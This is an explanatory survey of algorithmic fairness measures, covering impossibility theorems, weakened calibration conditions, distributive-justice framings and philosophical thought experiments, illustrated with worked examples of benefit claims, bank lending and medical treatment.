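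Someone has to choose between these outcomes, and neither proof gives a reason to prefer one. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that they did not intend to recommend how to resolve the conflict. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (2024), one of them, Raghavan, later surveyed the responses of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers and found no consensus on which measure should come first.

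The proofs also leave open whether all the measures matter morally. Chouldechova's identity would also hold for left-handed and right-handed claimants, or for a system that predicts who likes football. She warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If only one of the measures is a requirement of fairness, as some philosophers argue, the theorems still hold but don't rule out fair decisions, because an agency could meet that requirement and ignore the other measures.

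Franke makes a related point about the word "trade-offs" in the title of Kleinberg and colleagues' paper. They proved that nobody can equalize all the measures at once. Whether we may give up some equality on one measure to gain more on another is a moral question, and moral theories answer it differently. Someone who thinks honest claimants have a right to equal false positive rates would refuse to give up that right for better predictive values, however large the improvement.

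### Choosing an inequality knowingly

Choosing a fairness measure raises the question of whether a foreseen but unwanted effect counts as intended, as did the case of the manufacturer who can foresee that an oximeter will mislead some patients. Suppose the agency equalizes both error rates, knowing that half of its flags in group B will then be wrong. The agency accepts that result but does not want it. Franke calls this oblique intent, and he thinks some version of it occurs almost every time anyone chooses a measure, since there are so many measures to equalize and so many groups to compare.

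In Franke's view, the agency discriminates only if it made the choice "deviously", to exclude certain cases. Otherwise its choice is second-level arbitrariness, even if the agency made it deliberately and after long thought. Franke classes pardons the same way, and the agency had to leave at least one measure unequal whatever it did.

An auditor who doesn't know the theorems could easily misreport such a case. If she assumes that all three measures should match, the system will fail her test and she will report uneven application of a standard, although no realistic system could have passed. If she asks instead why the agency equalized the error rates but not the predictive values, the same figures look like evidence of a biased choice of standard. Franke thinks a more sophisticated test would check several measures together and show how they depend on one another.

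The theorem does not fully excuse the agency, though. Some inequality was unavoidable, but the agency chose which one, and so decided who would be disadvantaged. Franke himself says that many instances of discrimination are probably cases of oblique intent, in which someone has no particular wish to exclude a group but accepts its exclusion as a side effect of pursuing another aim. It is unclear why a side effect should count as discrimination in those cases but as arbitrariness in this one. Perhaps the best answer is that an ordinary side effect can often be avoided altogether, whereas the agency could only move the inequality from one measure to another.

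Even that answer would not cover an agency that preferred equal error rates because members of group B rarely complain. Such an agency would not be aiming to exclude anyone, so its choice would be arbitrary on Franke's definition, but the 120 honest people it added to the review list would probably judge the choice more harshly. It would help to know whether the agency would have chosen the same measure if the figures for the two groups had been reversed, and whether it settled on its measure before it saw any results by group.

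### Asking for less than calibration

Several researchers have tried to soften the result by keeping part of what each measure was meant to protect. Raghavan describes a proposal by Reich and Vijaykumar to apply the measures at different stages, calibrating the scores and equalizing the error rates of the decisions based on them. For example, in the last column of the table, 80% of flagged people and 20% of the others in group A had overclaimed, so their scores would be 0.8 and 0.2. In group B, the corresponding scores would be 0.5 and 0.06. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.4 flags exactly the people flagged in the table, with error rates of 20% in both groups.

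This is consistent with both theorems, because the average scores are still unbalanced and the predictive values of the flags are still 80% and 50%. The scheme works only if officials apply the threshold mechanically. An official who could see the scores would notice that flagged people in group B have a score of 0.5 and might well treat them more gently. DWP's practice of not telling staff the score would prevent that, but it would also withhold the information that calibration is supposed to provide.

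A related idea is to let the system pass some cases to a person, so that the cases it keeps have the same base rate in both groups. The system can then satisfy all the measures on the cases it decides. Raghavan points out that the theorems still apply to the whole process, including the person's decisions.

Philosophers have tried to weaken calibration. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) examined a condition called Base Rate Tracking, which allows a group's average score to differ from its base rate as long as the difference is the same for every group. The flags in the last column can be turned into scores by giving every flagged person 0.8 and everyone else 0.1. These scores are balanced, since honest claimants average 0.24 and overclaimers 0.66 in both groups. But they violate Base Rate Tracking, because group A's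 average score is 0.45, which is 0.05 below its base rate, while group B's is 0.32, which is 0.12 above. Stewart and colleagues proved that balanced scores always violate the condition unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Comparing ratios instead of differences does not avoid the conflict.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, defend a still weaker condition, Spanning, that avoids the conflict. It requires only that each group's base rate lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. The scores of 0.8 and 0.1 meet it, because the base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 both fall between them. So a system can satisfy both Spanning and balance even though the base rates differ and it makes mistakes. A system would violate Spanning if every member of group B had a score of at least 0.3, because it would then overestimate the risk of the group as a whole.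 An auditor could establish that without looking at group A.

However, Spanning removes the conflict mainly by giving up most of what made calibration useful. In the example, 80% of the people in group A with a score of 0.8 overclaimed, but only 50% of those in group B with the same score did. An official would again have a reason to treat people with the same score differently because of their group. Spanning is also very easy to satisfy. An agency that gave each claimant a score of 0 or 1 by tossing a coin would satisfy both Spanning and balance, or come very close, in any two large groups. Nielsen and Stewart accept that a biased system can satisfy Spanning, because they propose it as a necessary condition of fairness, not a sufficient one.

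Benjamin Eva, who devised Base Rate Tracking, also suggested Spacing, a condition that requires a group's average score to be within some distance t of its base rate. Nielsen and Stewart reply that nobody has explained how to choose t. If t is 0.2, the scores of 0.8 and 0.1 pass, and if t is 0.1, they fail because of group B. A system could also pass by scoring everyone in a group at exactly t above the base rate, even though this overestimates the group's risk. If t is zero, Spacing implies Base Rate Tracking, and the conflict with balance returns. Anyone who adopts Spacing therefore also has to choose t, and that choice could be as arbitrary as the choice of measure it was meant to make easier.

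### Reducing the difference in base rates

In *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, Sahlgren (2024) proposes changing the conditions under which the theorems apply. He borrows political philosophers' distinction between hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, which rule an outcome out, and soft constraints, such as institutions, money and culture, which only make it less likely. Perfect prediction is probably out of reach, but no law of logic or nature keeps base rates unequal. Sahlgren makes what he calls a "cautiously optimistic" argument that people could make fairness possible over time by working together to remove the inequalities that feed into local decisions. He also recommends looking at smaller populations, in which base rates may already be close, instead of building one model for everybody.

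For the benefit agency, this might begin with finding out why group A overclaims more often. Perhaps many of its members have irregular earnings and the claim form handles those badly. If a better form cut group A's base rate from 50% to 30%, and the agency could keep the group's predictive value and false negative rate unchanged, its false positive rate would fall from 20% to 8.6%, compared with 5% for group B. This would help honest claimants even though a gap remained, and people who would otherwise have overclaimed by mistake would avoid a debt.

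Some of the gap may also come from the records rather than from what people did. Chouldechova warns that the data on reoffending include only people whom the police caught. In the FBI figures she cites, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders in one group more often than in another, a fairness test based on those records may mislead. Similarly, an agency that had investigated group A more closely for years would have found more overclaims there. Checking both groups equally might then narrow the recorded gap without any change in how people behave. Sahlgren's advice to think locally has a similar weakness. An agency could draw the boundaries of its local population so that the base rates matched, then tell claimants that the system was fairer even though their treatment had not changed.

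Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the impossibility arises from analysing decisions in isolation, and wants reformers to address the injustices behind the data. Other scholars whom Raghavan discusses would change what happens after a prediction. If the agency responded to a flag by offering help with the form instead of delaying payment, the theorems would still hold, but being flagged would matter less to an honest claimant.

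Erman, Furendal and Möller are partly sympathetic to Sahlgren's proposal. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* (2025), they argue that feasibility is important but cannot replace moral analysis. They point out that almost any ideal is achievable in a small enough setting, so a local model's success may be weak evidence of fairness elsewhere. A society might be fairer overall with a widely used system that has unequal base rates than with a narrow one that has equal base rates. It might also reasonably accept a little less fairness now in exchange for more later. Not all gaps in base rates matter, either. A gap between men and women probably does, but few people would spend money on equalizing base rates across shoe sizes.

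Erman and colleagues also find the phrase "over time" too vague, since it could refer to next year's data or to the distant future. They do not conclude that people should aim only for what looks achievable today, and they cite the abolition of slavery and votes for women as changes that many people once thought impossible. But they object that an agency also needs to know what to do in the meantime, whether to stop using its system while the base rates differ or whether some second-best option is acceptable. They think a predictive system may still be the most just procedure available, depending on the case. To find out, the agency in the example would have to compare each column of the table with the results it would get if its staff chose which claims to review, and the same identity would limit those results too.

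## Moral analysis of the measures: what each one assumes

An agency that must give up one fairness measure to meet another needs a view of what people are owed. It has usually assumed one already, because every measure depends on such a view. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) makes these views explicit by rewriting the common group measures as special cases of a single formula.

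### Four choices inside a formula

For two groups of loan applicants, X and Y, the formula is:

E(U | J = j, A = X) = E(U | J = j, A = Y)

In words, among people with equal claims to a benefit, the average benefit must be the same in both groups. U is the decision's benefit or harm to the person it is about, which Baumann and colleagues call the utility of the decision subject. A stands for the groups to compare. J, the "claim differentiator", is whatever justifies giving some people more than others, such as need or merit, so people with the same value of J have equal claims. The equals sign is also a choice, because it expresses equality, which is one pattern of justice and could be replaced with another, such as making the worse-off group as well off as possible.

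To fill in U for a loan, someone has to put a number on each of four outcomes. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, uses these:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused | 0 | −1 |
| Approved | −5 | +10 |

Borrowers who repay get the use of the money, and borrowers who default end up in debt. Refused applicants who would have repaid lose only a little time, because Baumann assumes that another bank will lend to them. In a town with one bank, a value of −1 for these applicants would be much too mild. Only the relative sizes of the differences between the four numbers matter, since doubling all the numbers, or adding the same amount to each, would not change whether two averages are equal. Baumann suggests that applicants' representatives and outside experts settle the numbers by discussion.

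### Three measures applied to a loan

Suppose a bank's system flags applicants whom it expects to default, and the bank refuses them. A false positive is then an applicant who would have repaid but was refused. Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group X and 50 in group Y would repay. (Real default rates are much lower, and a real bank would not know what the people it refused would have done.)

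| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Would repay, approved | 72 | 45 |
| Would repay, refused | 8 | 5 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 12 | 30 |
| Share approved | 80% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value (share of refusals that are correct) | 60% | 86% |

The bank passes one test and fails two. The tests differ in what they count as a benefit and in whose claims they recognise:

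| Measure | Benefit | People with equal claims | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Getting a loan | All applicants | Equality |
| Equal false positive rates | Getting a loan | Applicants who would repay | Equality |
| Equal predictive value | Not being refused by mistake | Applicants whom the bank refused | Equality |

Someone who insists on demographic parity assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone and that all applicants are equally entitled to one. The second assumption is most plausible when the applicants are not responsible for the difference in repayment between groups. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?*, describe two ways this could happen in lending. Clerks might be more lenient about men's late payments, so that the records understate how reliably women repay compared with men. Or women might really repay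 less often, because more of them are single parents with unpredictable expenses.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, use counterexamples to reject the rule that demographic parity is the right measure whenever a gap comes from bad records or unjust circumstances. Weerts and colleagues give a similar counterexample. In it, members of one group are more likely to get a deadly disease because past injustice has left them in areas without affordable healthy food. A preventive treatment has severe side effects, so it helps only people who would otherwise fall ill. Demographic parity would require doctors to diagnose fewer people in the high-risk group, and so to withhold treatment from people who need it, which would add to the injustice that caused the gap.

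Requiring equal false positive rates assumes that only applicants who would repay have a claim. With Baumann and colleagues' numbers, these applicants get an average benefit of 8.9 in both groups. The view is attractive because loans are meant for people who would repay, but it ignores the 28 people who borrowed and defaulted, 20 of them in group Y. Baumann and colleagues ask whether that is acceptable. The measure also treats every refusal of a good applicant as equally bad, but Weerts and colleagues point out that a refusal is worse for someone who struggles to get credit elsewhere because of other lenders' unconscious bias. If clerks have been lenient with men, the records will misidentify who would repay, and the measure will leave out some women with as good a claim as the men it includes.

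Hardt and colleagues call this measure equal opportunity. Baumann and colleagues count approval, not refusal, as the positive result. On their labelling, equal false positive rates would mean that people who will default have the same chance of a loan in both groups, which is a very different moral demand.

Equal predictive value, applied to refusals, requires that they be correct equally often in both groups. (A bank can more easily check the equivalent for approvals, that equal shares of borrowers repay.) On this measure, people have a claim because the bank refused them. This is odd, since we normally expect a decision to respond to claims that people already have. Suppose the bank refused 50 people in group Y, 30 who would default and 20 who would repay. Then 60% of its refusals would be correct in each group, and it would satisfy the measure. But it would be refusing 40% of the good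 applicants in group Y and only 10% of those in group X. The claim makes more sense if other lenders can see the refusal. An applicant from group Y could then reasonably object if refusals in her group were more often wrong.

### Changing one choice at a time

Suppose the bank satisfies demographic parity by approving 15 more people in group Y, so that it approves 80 in each group. Of the 15, three repay and 12 default. The groups are now equal if the benefit is getting a loan, but not if it is getting a loan and repaying it, because 72 people in group X do both and only 48 in group Y.

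With Baumann's numbers, the change even makes group Y worse off, reducing its average benefit from 3.45 to 3.18. An applicant gains from a loan on average only if she has at least a 31% chance of repaying it, and only 20% of the extra borrowers repaid. But this result depends on how much a default harms the borrower. If the bank wrote off most of the debt, reducing that harm from 5 to 1, the same 15 loans would raise the group's average benefit.

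Baumann and colleagues make a similar point about a cancer drug. They measure harm in lost years of healthy life, scoring a year without treatment −0.4, a year with treatment but no side effects 0, and a year with treatment and side effects −0.8. With these scores, a patient should take the drug only if she has at least an even chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital already treats everyone whose chance is better than that. Fewer patients in the minority group qualify, because side effects are more common among them. To equalize treatment rates, the hospital could treat minority patients with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects, whose expected score would fall from −0.4 to −0.56. Or it could stop treating some majority patients who would benefit. Neither change would help anyone on average. This conclusion also depends on the scores chosen. If the score with side effects were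 −0.5, the drug would be worth taking at a 20% chance of avoiding them, and treating more minority patients could be good for them.

The pattern of distribution can also reverse a verdict. Suppose the bank starts accepting bank statements as well as payslips, and now refuses only four of the 80 good applicants in group X and four of the 50 in group Y. Its false positive rates are now 5% and 8%, so it fails a test that it used to pass, although good applicants in both groups are better off. To pass again without harming group Y, it would have to turn away two or three more good applicants from group X only for the sake of equality. Philosophers call the objection to such a requirement the levelling-down objection. Weerts and colleagues note that the method Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalizing error rates can level down in this way. If a model predicts better for one group at every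 threshold, the method randomizes some of that group's decisions until they are as inaccurate as the other group's.

Under the maximin pattern, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the bank should make the worse-off group as well off as it can. The new policy is better by this standard because it raises that group's average benefit among good applicants from 8.9 to 9.12. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi take a starker reason to doubt equality from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are 40 units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. They add that maximin is harder to check than equality. An auditor can see from the results whether two groups are equal, but she needs to know what other policies were feasible to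 tell whether the worse-off group could have done better.

Other patterns also require choosing a number. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach some minimum. If the minimum is an average benefit of 9, the bank's new policy passes and its old one fails, but if it is 8.5, both pass. Prioritarianism adds up the groups' averages after giving extra weight to the worse-off group. Suppose group Y is worse off, and a change would raise group X's average by 1 and lower Y's by 0.4. The change is an improvement if Y's weight is 2, but not if it is 3.

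The result of a fairness measure also depends on which groups are compared. If a bank approves 40 of 50 young men, 20 of 50 older men, 20 of 50 young women and 40 of 50 older women, its approval rate is 60% for men, for women, for the young and for the old. Only a comparison of the four smaller groups shows that the bank approves young women half as often as young men. Baumann and colleagues accept that averages can hide such differences. They recommend comparing socially important groups where membership plausibly helps to cause the inequality, and they warn that moral judgements become harder as the number of groups grows.

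A bank that chooses equal false positive rates because it thinks good applicants deserve an equal chance has made a value judgement. That judgement may be sound, and the bank would have had to make one whichever measure it chose. The formula cannot show whether the choice was biased in Nozick's sense or arbitrary in Franke's, because a careful bank and a devious one could apply it in the same way.

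Some theories of justice do not fit the formula at all. Baumann and colleagues give the example of Nozick's theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), under which a distribution is just if people acquired what they have legitimately, whatever the resulting pattern. Someone who agreed with Nozick would not expect comparing averages to settle whether the bank lent justly.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi make a different objection to linking group measures directly to theories of justice. Most such theories concern what each individual should get, while a group measure compares averages. They therefore think group measures should be used to check whether departures from the ideal fall more heavily on one group. If the ideal is that everyone who would repay gets a loan, the bank in the first table departed from it 13 times, and equal false positive rates mean only that it spread these mistakes evenly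 across the groups. The rates would also be equal if the bank had refused half of the good applicants in each group.

### Difference or ratio

Even people who agree on all four choices can disagree about how large a gap is, because they can subtract one rate from the other or divide one by the other. Compare two banks:

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved in group X | 2% | 80% |
| Approved in group Y | 1% | 60% |
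| Difference | 1 point | 20 points |
| Ratio of approval rates (Y to X) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ratio of refusal rates (X to Y) | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Bank 2 is worse if we measure the difference in approval rates. If each group has 1,000 applicants, group Y gets 200 fewer loans than group X at Bank 2 and only ten fewer at Bank 1. Bank 1 is worse if we use the ratio of approval rates, because applicants from group X are twice as likely to succeed there as those from group Y. Bank 2 is worse again if we use the ratio of refusal rates, although this ratio describes the same decisions. The difference seems more informative if we care how many people miss out, and the ratio of approval rates if we care how much harder it is for a member of group Y to get something scarce. Both concerns are reasonable, and we cannot choose between them by arithmetic.

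The choice has practical effects. US hiring guidelines from 1978 include a "four-fifths rule", under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if one group's hiring rate is less than four fifths of another's. Hertweck and colleagues report in their 2021 paper that vendors of hiring software treat this rule of thumb as a strict limit. Both banks' approval rates would fail the rule, but Bank 1's would pass if the rule instead allowed a difference of up to five percentage points.

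Ratios cause a further problem when the quantity is a benefit score. In the first loan table, the average benefit with Baumann's numbers was 6.72 in group X and 3.45 in group Y, a ratio of 0.51. Adding 10 to all four numbers changes nobody's situation, but it raises the averages to 16.72 and 13.45 and the ratio to 0.80, just enough to satisfy a four-fifths rule. The difference stays at 3.27, but doubling the numbers would double it, so a fixed limit on the difference is meaningful only once the scale is set.

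Small groups make any fixed limit unreliable. If a bank approves 80% of group X and six of ten applicants from group Y, the ratio of the approval rates is 0.75, and one more approval in group Y would raise it to 0.875. According to Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, auditors usually calculate a single figure and compare it with a fixed limit, which leads to false alarms in small groups and missed disparities in large ones. Ferrara would instead use statistical tests that account for group size. That would help, but someone would still have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and so whether it is worse to accuse a fair bank or to clear an unfair one.

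### Building several goals into a system

Auditors apply a fairness measure to decisions a bank has already made. Developers can also build the measure into training, so that the program searches for a model that scores well on it. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, observes that people who test systems typically treat a measure as a necessary condition for fairness, while people who train them treat it as a sufficient one. He attributes the main problems with fairness measures to a misunderstanding of what they are.

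Fairness is rarely the only goal in training, because the bank also wants to make money. In Baumann's example, the bank earns 10% interest on each loan and loses the whole amount if the borrower defaults, so on average it profits only from applicants with more than a 91% chance of repaying. Applicants gain on average if their chance is above 31%. Using German credit data, Baumann tried about 160,000 combinations of lending thresholds for men and women and plotted the bank's profit against the benefit to the worse-off group, counting only people who repay. The interesting combinations are the Pareto optimal ones, where neither figure can be improved without worsening the other.

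Champion (2025), in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, asks which values could justify one method of finding such solutions over another, leaving aside what actually motivates designers. Suppose a bank could train any of three models:

| | Wrong predictions | Gap between groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model 1 | 10% | 12 points |
| Model 2 | 12% | 5 points |
| Model 3 | 18% | 3 points |

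All three are Pareto optimal. A model with 13% wrong predictions and a gap of six points would not be, because Model 2 is better on both counts. A program can search for such models by minimizing the percentage of wrong predictions plus a weight times the gap. A weight of 0.2 leads to Model 1, a weight of 1 to Model 2 and a weight of 4 to Model 3. Champion calls this kind of search "biased" because the priorities steer it towards a particular solution. The term is technical and does not mean that the search is unfair. An "unbiased" search uses no priorities and looks for the whole range of Pareto optimal models.

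Champion argues that steered and unsteered searches both reliably find Pareto optimal models, so the aim of finding them does not settle which to use. The evidence includes a comparison by Liu and Vicente (2022) on predicting salaries. In some parts of the range, the unsteered search found better models for reducing gender disparities, while the steered search found better ones for reducing racial disparities. The two may be less evenly matched on some types of problem, since Liu and Vicente also tried harder problems on which the steered method did not produce results good enough to compare.

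The choice between a steered and an unsteered search therefore depends on other considerations. A steered search is quicker if the bank wants only one model. An unsteered search maps the range faster and in finer detail, which gives the bank more precise control over the final compromise, and it can take in new data without starting again. The level of detail matters morally because a coarse search could miss Model 2 and leave the bank to choose between a large gap and many mistakes.

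The bank must also decide whether to set its priorities before or after the search. If it fixes a weight of 4 in advance, it gets Model 3 and may never learn that Model 2 existed. If it searches first, it can see that moving from Model 2 to Model 3 raises the error rate by six points and narrows the gap by only two. Champion thinks setting priorities first seems justified when decision makers have clear requirements, and that searching first gives useful information to those who cannot state their preferences precisely.

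For second-level bias, setting the weight before or after seeing the results has both an advantage and a drawback. A bank that sets its weight in advance cannot adjust it to suit the results, but it may have little idea how a weight of 4 will affect people. Choosing afterwards lets the bank take the consequences into account, but it could use that knowledge to pick the model that turns away the most people from a group it would prefer not to serve.

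## Thought experiments: is one measure the right one?

If fairness required only one measure, a bank would have much less room to choose a measure badly, or for a bad reason. Philosophers have explored this possibility by inventing systems that are plainly fair and checking which measures they violate. If a plainly fair system violates a measure, fairness cannot require that measure.

### Coins and rooms

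*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) describes a much-discussed case. Each person in a population receives a random biased coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A program predicts who is a "heads person", someone whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's label as their risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

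Hedden considers this program perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, the label is not a stand-in for the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Now suppose that room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten with 0.6 and ten with 0.4. The coins land heads exactly as often as the labels suggest:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---:|---:|
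| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |

Each room has ten tails people, and the program wrongly labels three of them heads in room A and four in room B. These errors are false positives, so anyone who thinks fairness requires equal false positive rates must call the program unfair, although it treats everyone in both rooms the same way. The program violates ten of the eleven measures Hedden lists, including demographic parity, equal predictive values and both halves of equalized odds.

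The impossibility theorems do not explain these failures, because they apply only when base rates differ, and here half the people in each room are heads people. The error rates differ because the coins in room A are fairly easy to predict and those in room B are close to even, so the program makes four mistakes in room A and eight in room B. Randomly assigning these 40 people, 20 to each room, would produce this split only about once in 138 billion draws. But less lopsided splits violate the measures too, and Hedden needs only one possible case, since a measure is necessary for fairness only if every fair system meets it.

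Calibration within groups is the exception, since nine of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 are heads people and the scores match the results for the other labels too. Because the labels are accurate, calibration holds in this set-up however people are assigned to rooms. Holding in one case does not prove that fairness requires it, and Hedden concludes only that no measure is necessary "except perhaps" calibration. He separately argues, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did, that relying on a score without calibration would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group.

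Some may object that a prediction about a coin can't be unfair because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions, and still nobody would be treated worse because of their room. He also grants that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being there does not affect how a coin lands. He thinks these differences do not matter to a claim about what is necessary for fairness, but they do limit it. Someone could hold that fairness requires equal error rates only where past injustice has shaped the features a system relies on, and an example built on lotteries cannot refute that view.

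### Are people like coins?

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) object to drawing conclusions about people from Hedden's coin example. Hedden's labels describe each coin individually, and we could learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it a thousand times. Nearly all machine learning about people relies instead on data from other people. For example, a risk tool has to estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending from the records of similar defendants, because a court cannot release her a thousand times.

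*People are not coins* uses an analogy with whales to explain why this matters. Suppose someone claims that whales are healthy only if they are blue, and then a healthy red whale is found. If there are two types of whale, alpha and beta, and the red one is an alpha, the claim is false of whales in general but could still be true of betas. Likewise, equal error rates might be unnecessary for fair predictions in general but necessary for predictions based on other people's data. In a summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) says that she and her co-authors accept Hedden's argument and dispute only its relevance to machine learning.

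The whale argument shows only that such a requirement is possible. To make it plausible, Viganò and colleagues need a moral difference between the two ways of predicting. Their example is a car insurer, which could set a driver's premium from her own accident record or from the records of other people of her age and sex. The second method makes her pay for how other people drive. They consider this pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is a reason against the practice but other reasons can outweigh it. A doctor in an emergency, for example, may use statistics about a patient's group to save her life.

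On this view, an agency that predicts from other people's data needs a justification, and preventing a greater harm may not be enough. The agency may also have to ensure that the harm from its mistakes is proportionate across groups, and equalized odds could be the right way to check this. Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden's coin example gives no reason to rule it out.

Fleisher responds with a case in which all the coins in a factory's production run have the same bias, and the labels come from tosses of other coins in the run. The figures for the two rooms could be the same as before. The program would still seem fair, even if society used the program to allocate something scarce that it had decided to distribute by lottery. Viganò and colleagues could reply that a coin has no claim to be treated as an individual.

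Hedden gives a variation that is harder for them to answer. He imagines a calibrated system that predicts loan defaults or reoffending from any features at all, and that could have learned from thousands of other borrowers. The people it scores are then assigned to two rooms by lot. If the draw put more of the doubtful cases in room B, the error rates would differ, but the system would not treat anyone unfairly because of their room. So even when predictions are based on other people's data, fairness does not require equal error rates between every pair of groups, though it could still require them between groups that society treats differently.

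### Changing what counts as a mistake

The philosopher David Gray Grant defended equalized odds in 2023 by revising it. The usual version compares a prediction with what happened later, while Grant's compares it with what was true of the person at the time of the decision. Suppose a court classes two defendants as low-risk, each has a 10% chance of reoffending, and one does reoffend. Under the usual version, the court's prediction for that defendant is a false negative, but under Grant's, the court was right about both because both were low-risk when it decided.

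Hedden's program is always right in this sense, because it picks out exactly the coins that are more likely to land heads than tails. Both error rates are zero in both rooms, so the example does not violate Grant's measure.

The revision makes no difference when the fact already exists. A claimant has either overclaimed or not by the time the agency reviews her, so Grant's measure would require equal error rates in the ordinary sense. For predictions about the future, the measure is hard to check in practice, because an auditor can find out who reoffended but not who was low-risk. Grant accepts that we cannot always tell whether a procedure is fair. His measure still conflicts with calibration in most cases where base rates differ.

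Fleisher places Grant's version close to luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck. An agency that adopted Grant's version on those grounds would be taking a side in a dispute about justice. Grant also gives a counterexample to a rival measure, Base Rate Tracking. A lender overestimates risk only for Black applicants who are such safe borrowers that they all get their loans anyway. The scores violate the measure, but the error makes no difference to anyone.

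### Objections to calibration

People often defend calibration by saying that it gives a score the same meaning whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that it cannot, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups, and the following shares of them turn out to have the property it predicts:

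| | Men | Women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so at this score the system is calibrated by race and by age. But the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her score corresponds to an 80% chance if we think of her as white or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we combine all three. Calibration does not settle which group to use, a question philosophers call the reference class problem.

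Testing more groups helps, but it cannot remove the problem. Any system that makes mistakes is miscalibrated for some group, if only the group of people it was wrong about. Hu points out that if we knew the right group for every person, we could look up each person's probability directly and would not need calibration to protect us from misreading the scores. A defender could still claim that scores mean the same on average for Black and white people, but Hu calls that "cold comfort" to the individuals being scored. The difficulty is hard to see in Hedden's example because each person has only a room and a coin, and the label on the coin already gives the right probability.

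Hu's argument undermines a common reason for requiring calibration, but it does not show that a fair system can do without calibration. Hu leaves open that there may be better reasons to require it. The women in the table have a good complaint, because the system overstates their risk by an average of 12.5 percentage points. An auditor who tested the system only by race and age would still have passed it.

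Fleisher offers a more direct counterexample. A city wants to remove lead paint from houses. Missing an affected house could poison a child, and removing the paint is cheap by comparison, so the city's system gives every house the highest risk score. Houses owned by Black people are more likely to contain lead paint, so the same score corresponds to different rates of lead paint in the two groups, which violates calibration. Yet the city treats every house, and nobody has reason to complain. Hedden could answer that a score given to every house is not really a prediction, and that the decision to treat them all is what seems fair. Calibration could then remain a requirement for predictions, but an agency also has to justify its decisions.

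Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, compares algorithms with ordinary hiring. He imagines a job market in which past sexism has left men more likely than women to be qualified. Suppose half of the male applicants and a fifth of the female applicants are qualified, and an interview panel correctly judges 80% of both qualified and unqualified applicants of each sex. These are the same proportions as in the benefit example with equal error rates, so 80% of the men who pass are qualified, but only 50% of the women. To make these percentages equal, the employer would have to adjust the results afterwards, for instance by requiring more of the women. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no fairness reason to do so, and expects many people to agree.

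Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims cannot all be true: a lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring, it is unfair bias in sentencing, and hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. He is confident that we should judge algorithms as we judge people, but less sure which claim to give up. He leans towards allowing some violations of calibration where base rates differ. A defender of calibration could instead make a moral argument, which statistics could not settle, that hiring and sentencing do differ because a defendant whose score is too high may lose her liberty.

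### Hinsch's single requirement

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, would disagree about hiring. He argues that procedural fairness has a single formal requirement, which is that a system's predictive values be equal across demographic groups, though he would tolerate small differences. The requirement applies both to people the system flags and to those it doesn't. On his view, an applicant's sex may count against her if it actually helps predict performance.

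One of Hinsch's arguments rests on what the decision maker knows. An agency knows whom it has flagged, and the positive predictive value is calculated for exactly those people. The false positive rate is calculated only for honest people, but an agency that knew who they were would not need a prediction. Hinsch also argues that an auditor who finds unequal error rates must check the predictive values before blaming the system, because the difference may merely reflect unequal base rates. In 2023 he proposed a measure based on error rates himself, which he now considers a mistake.

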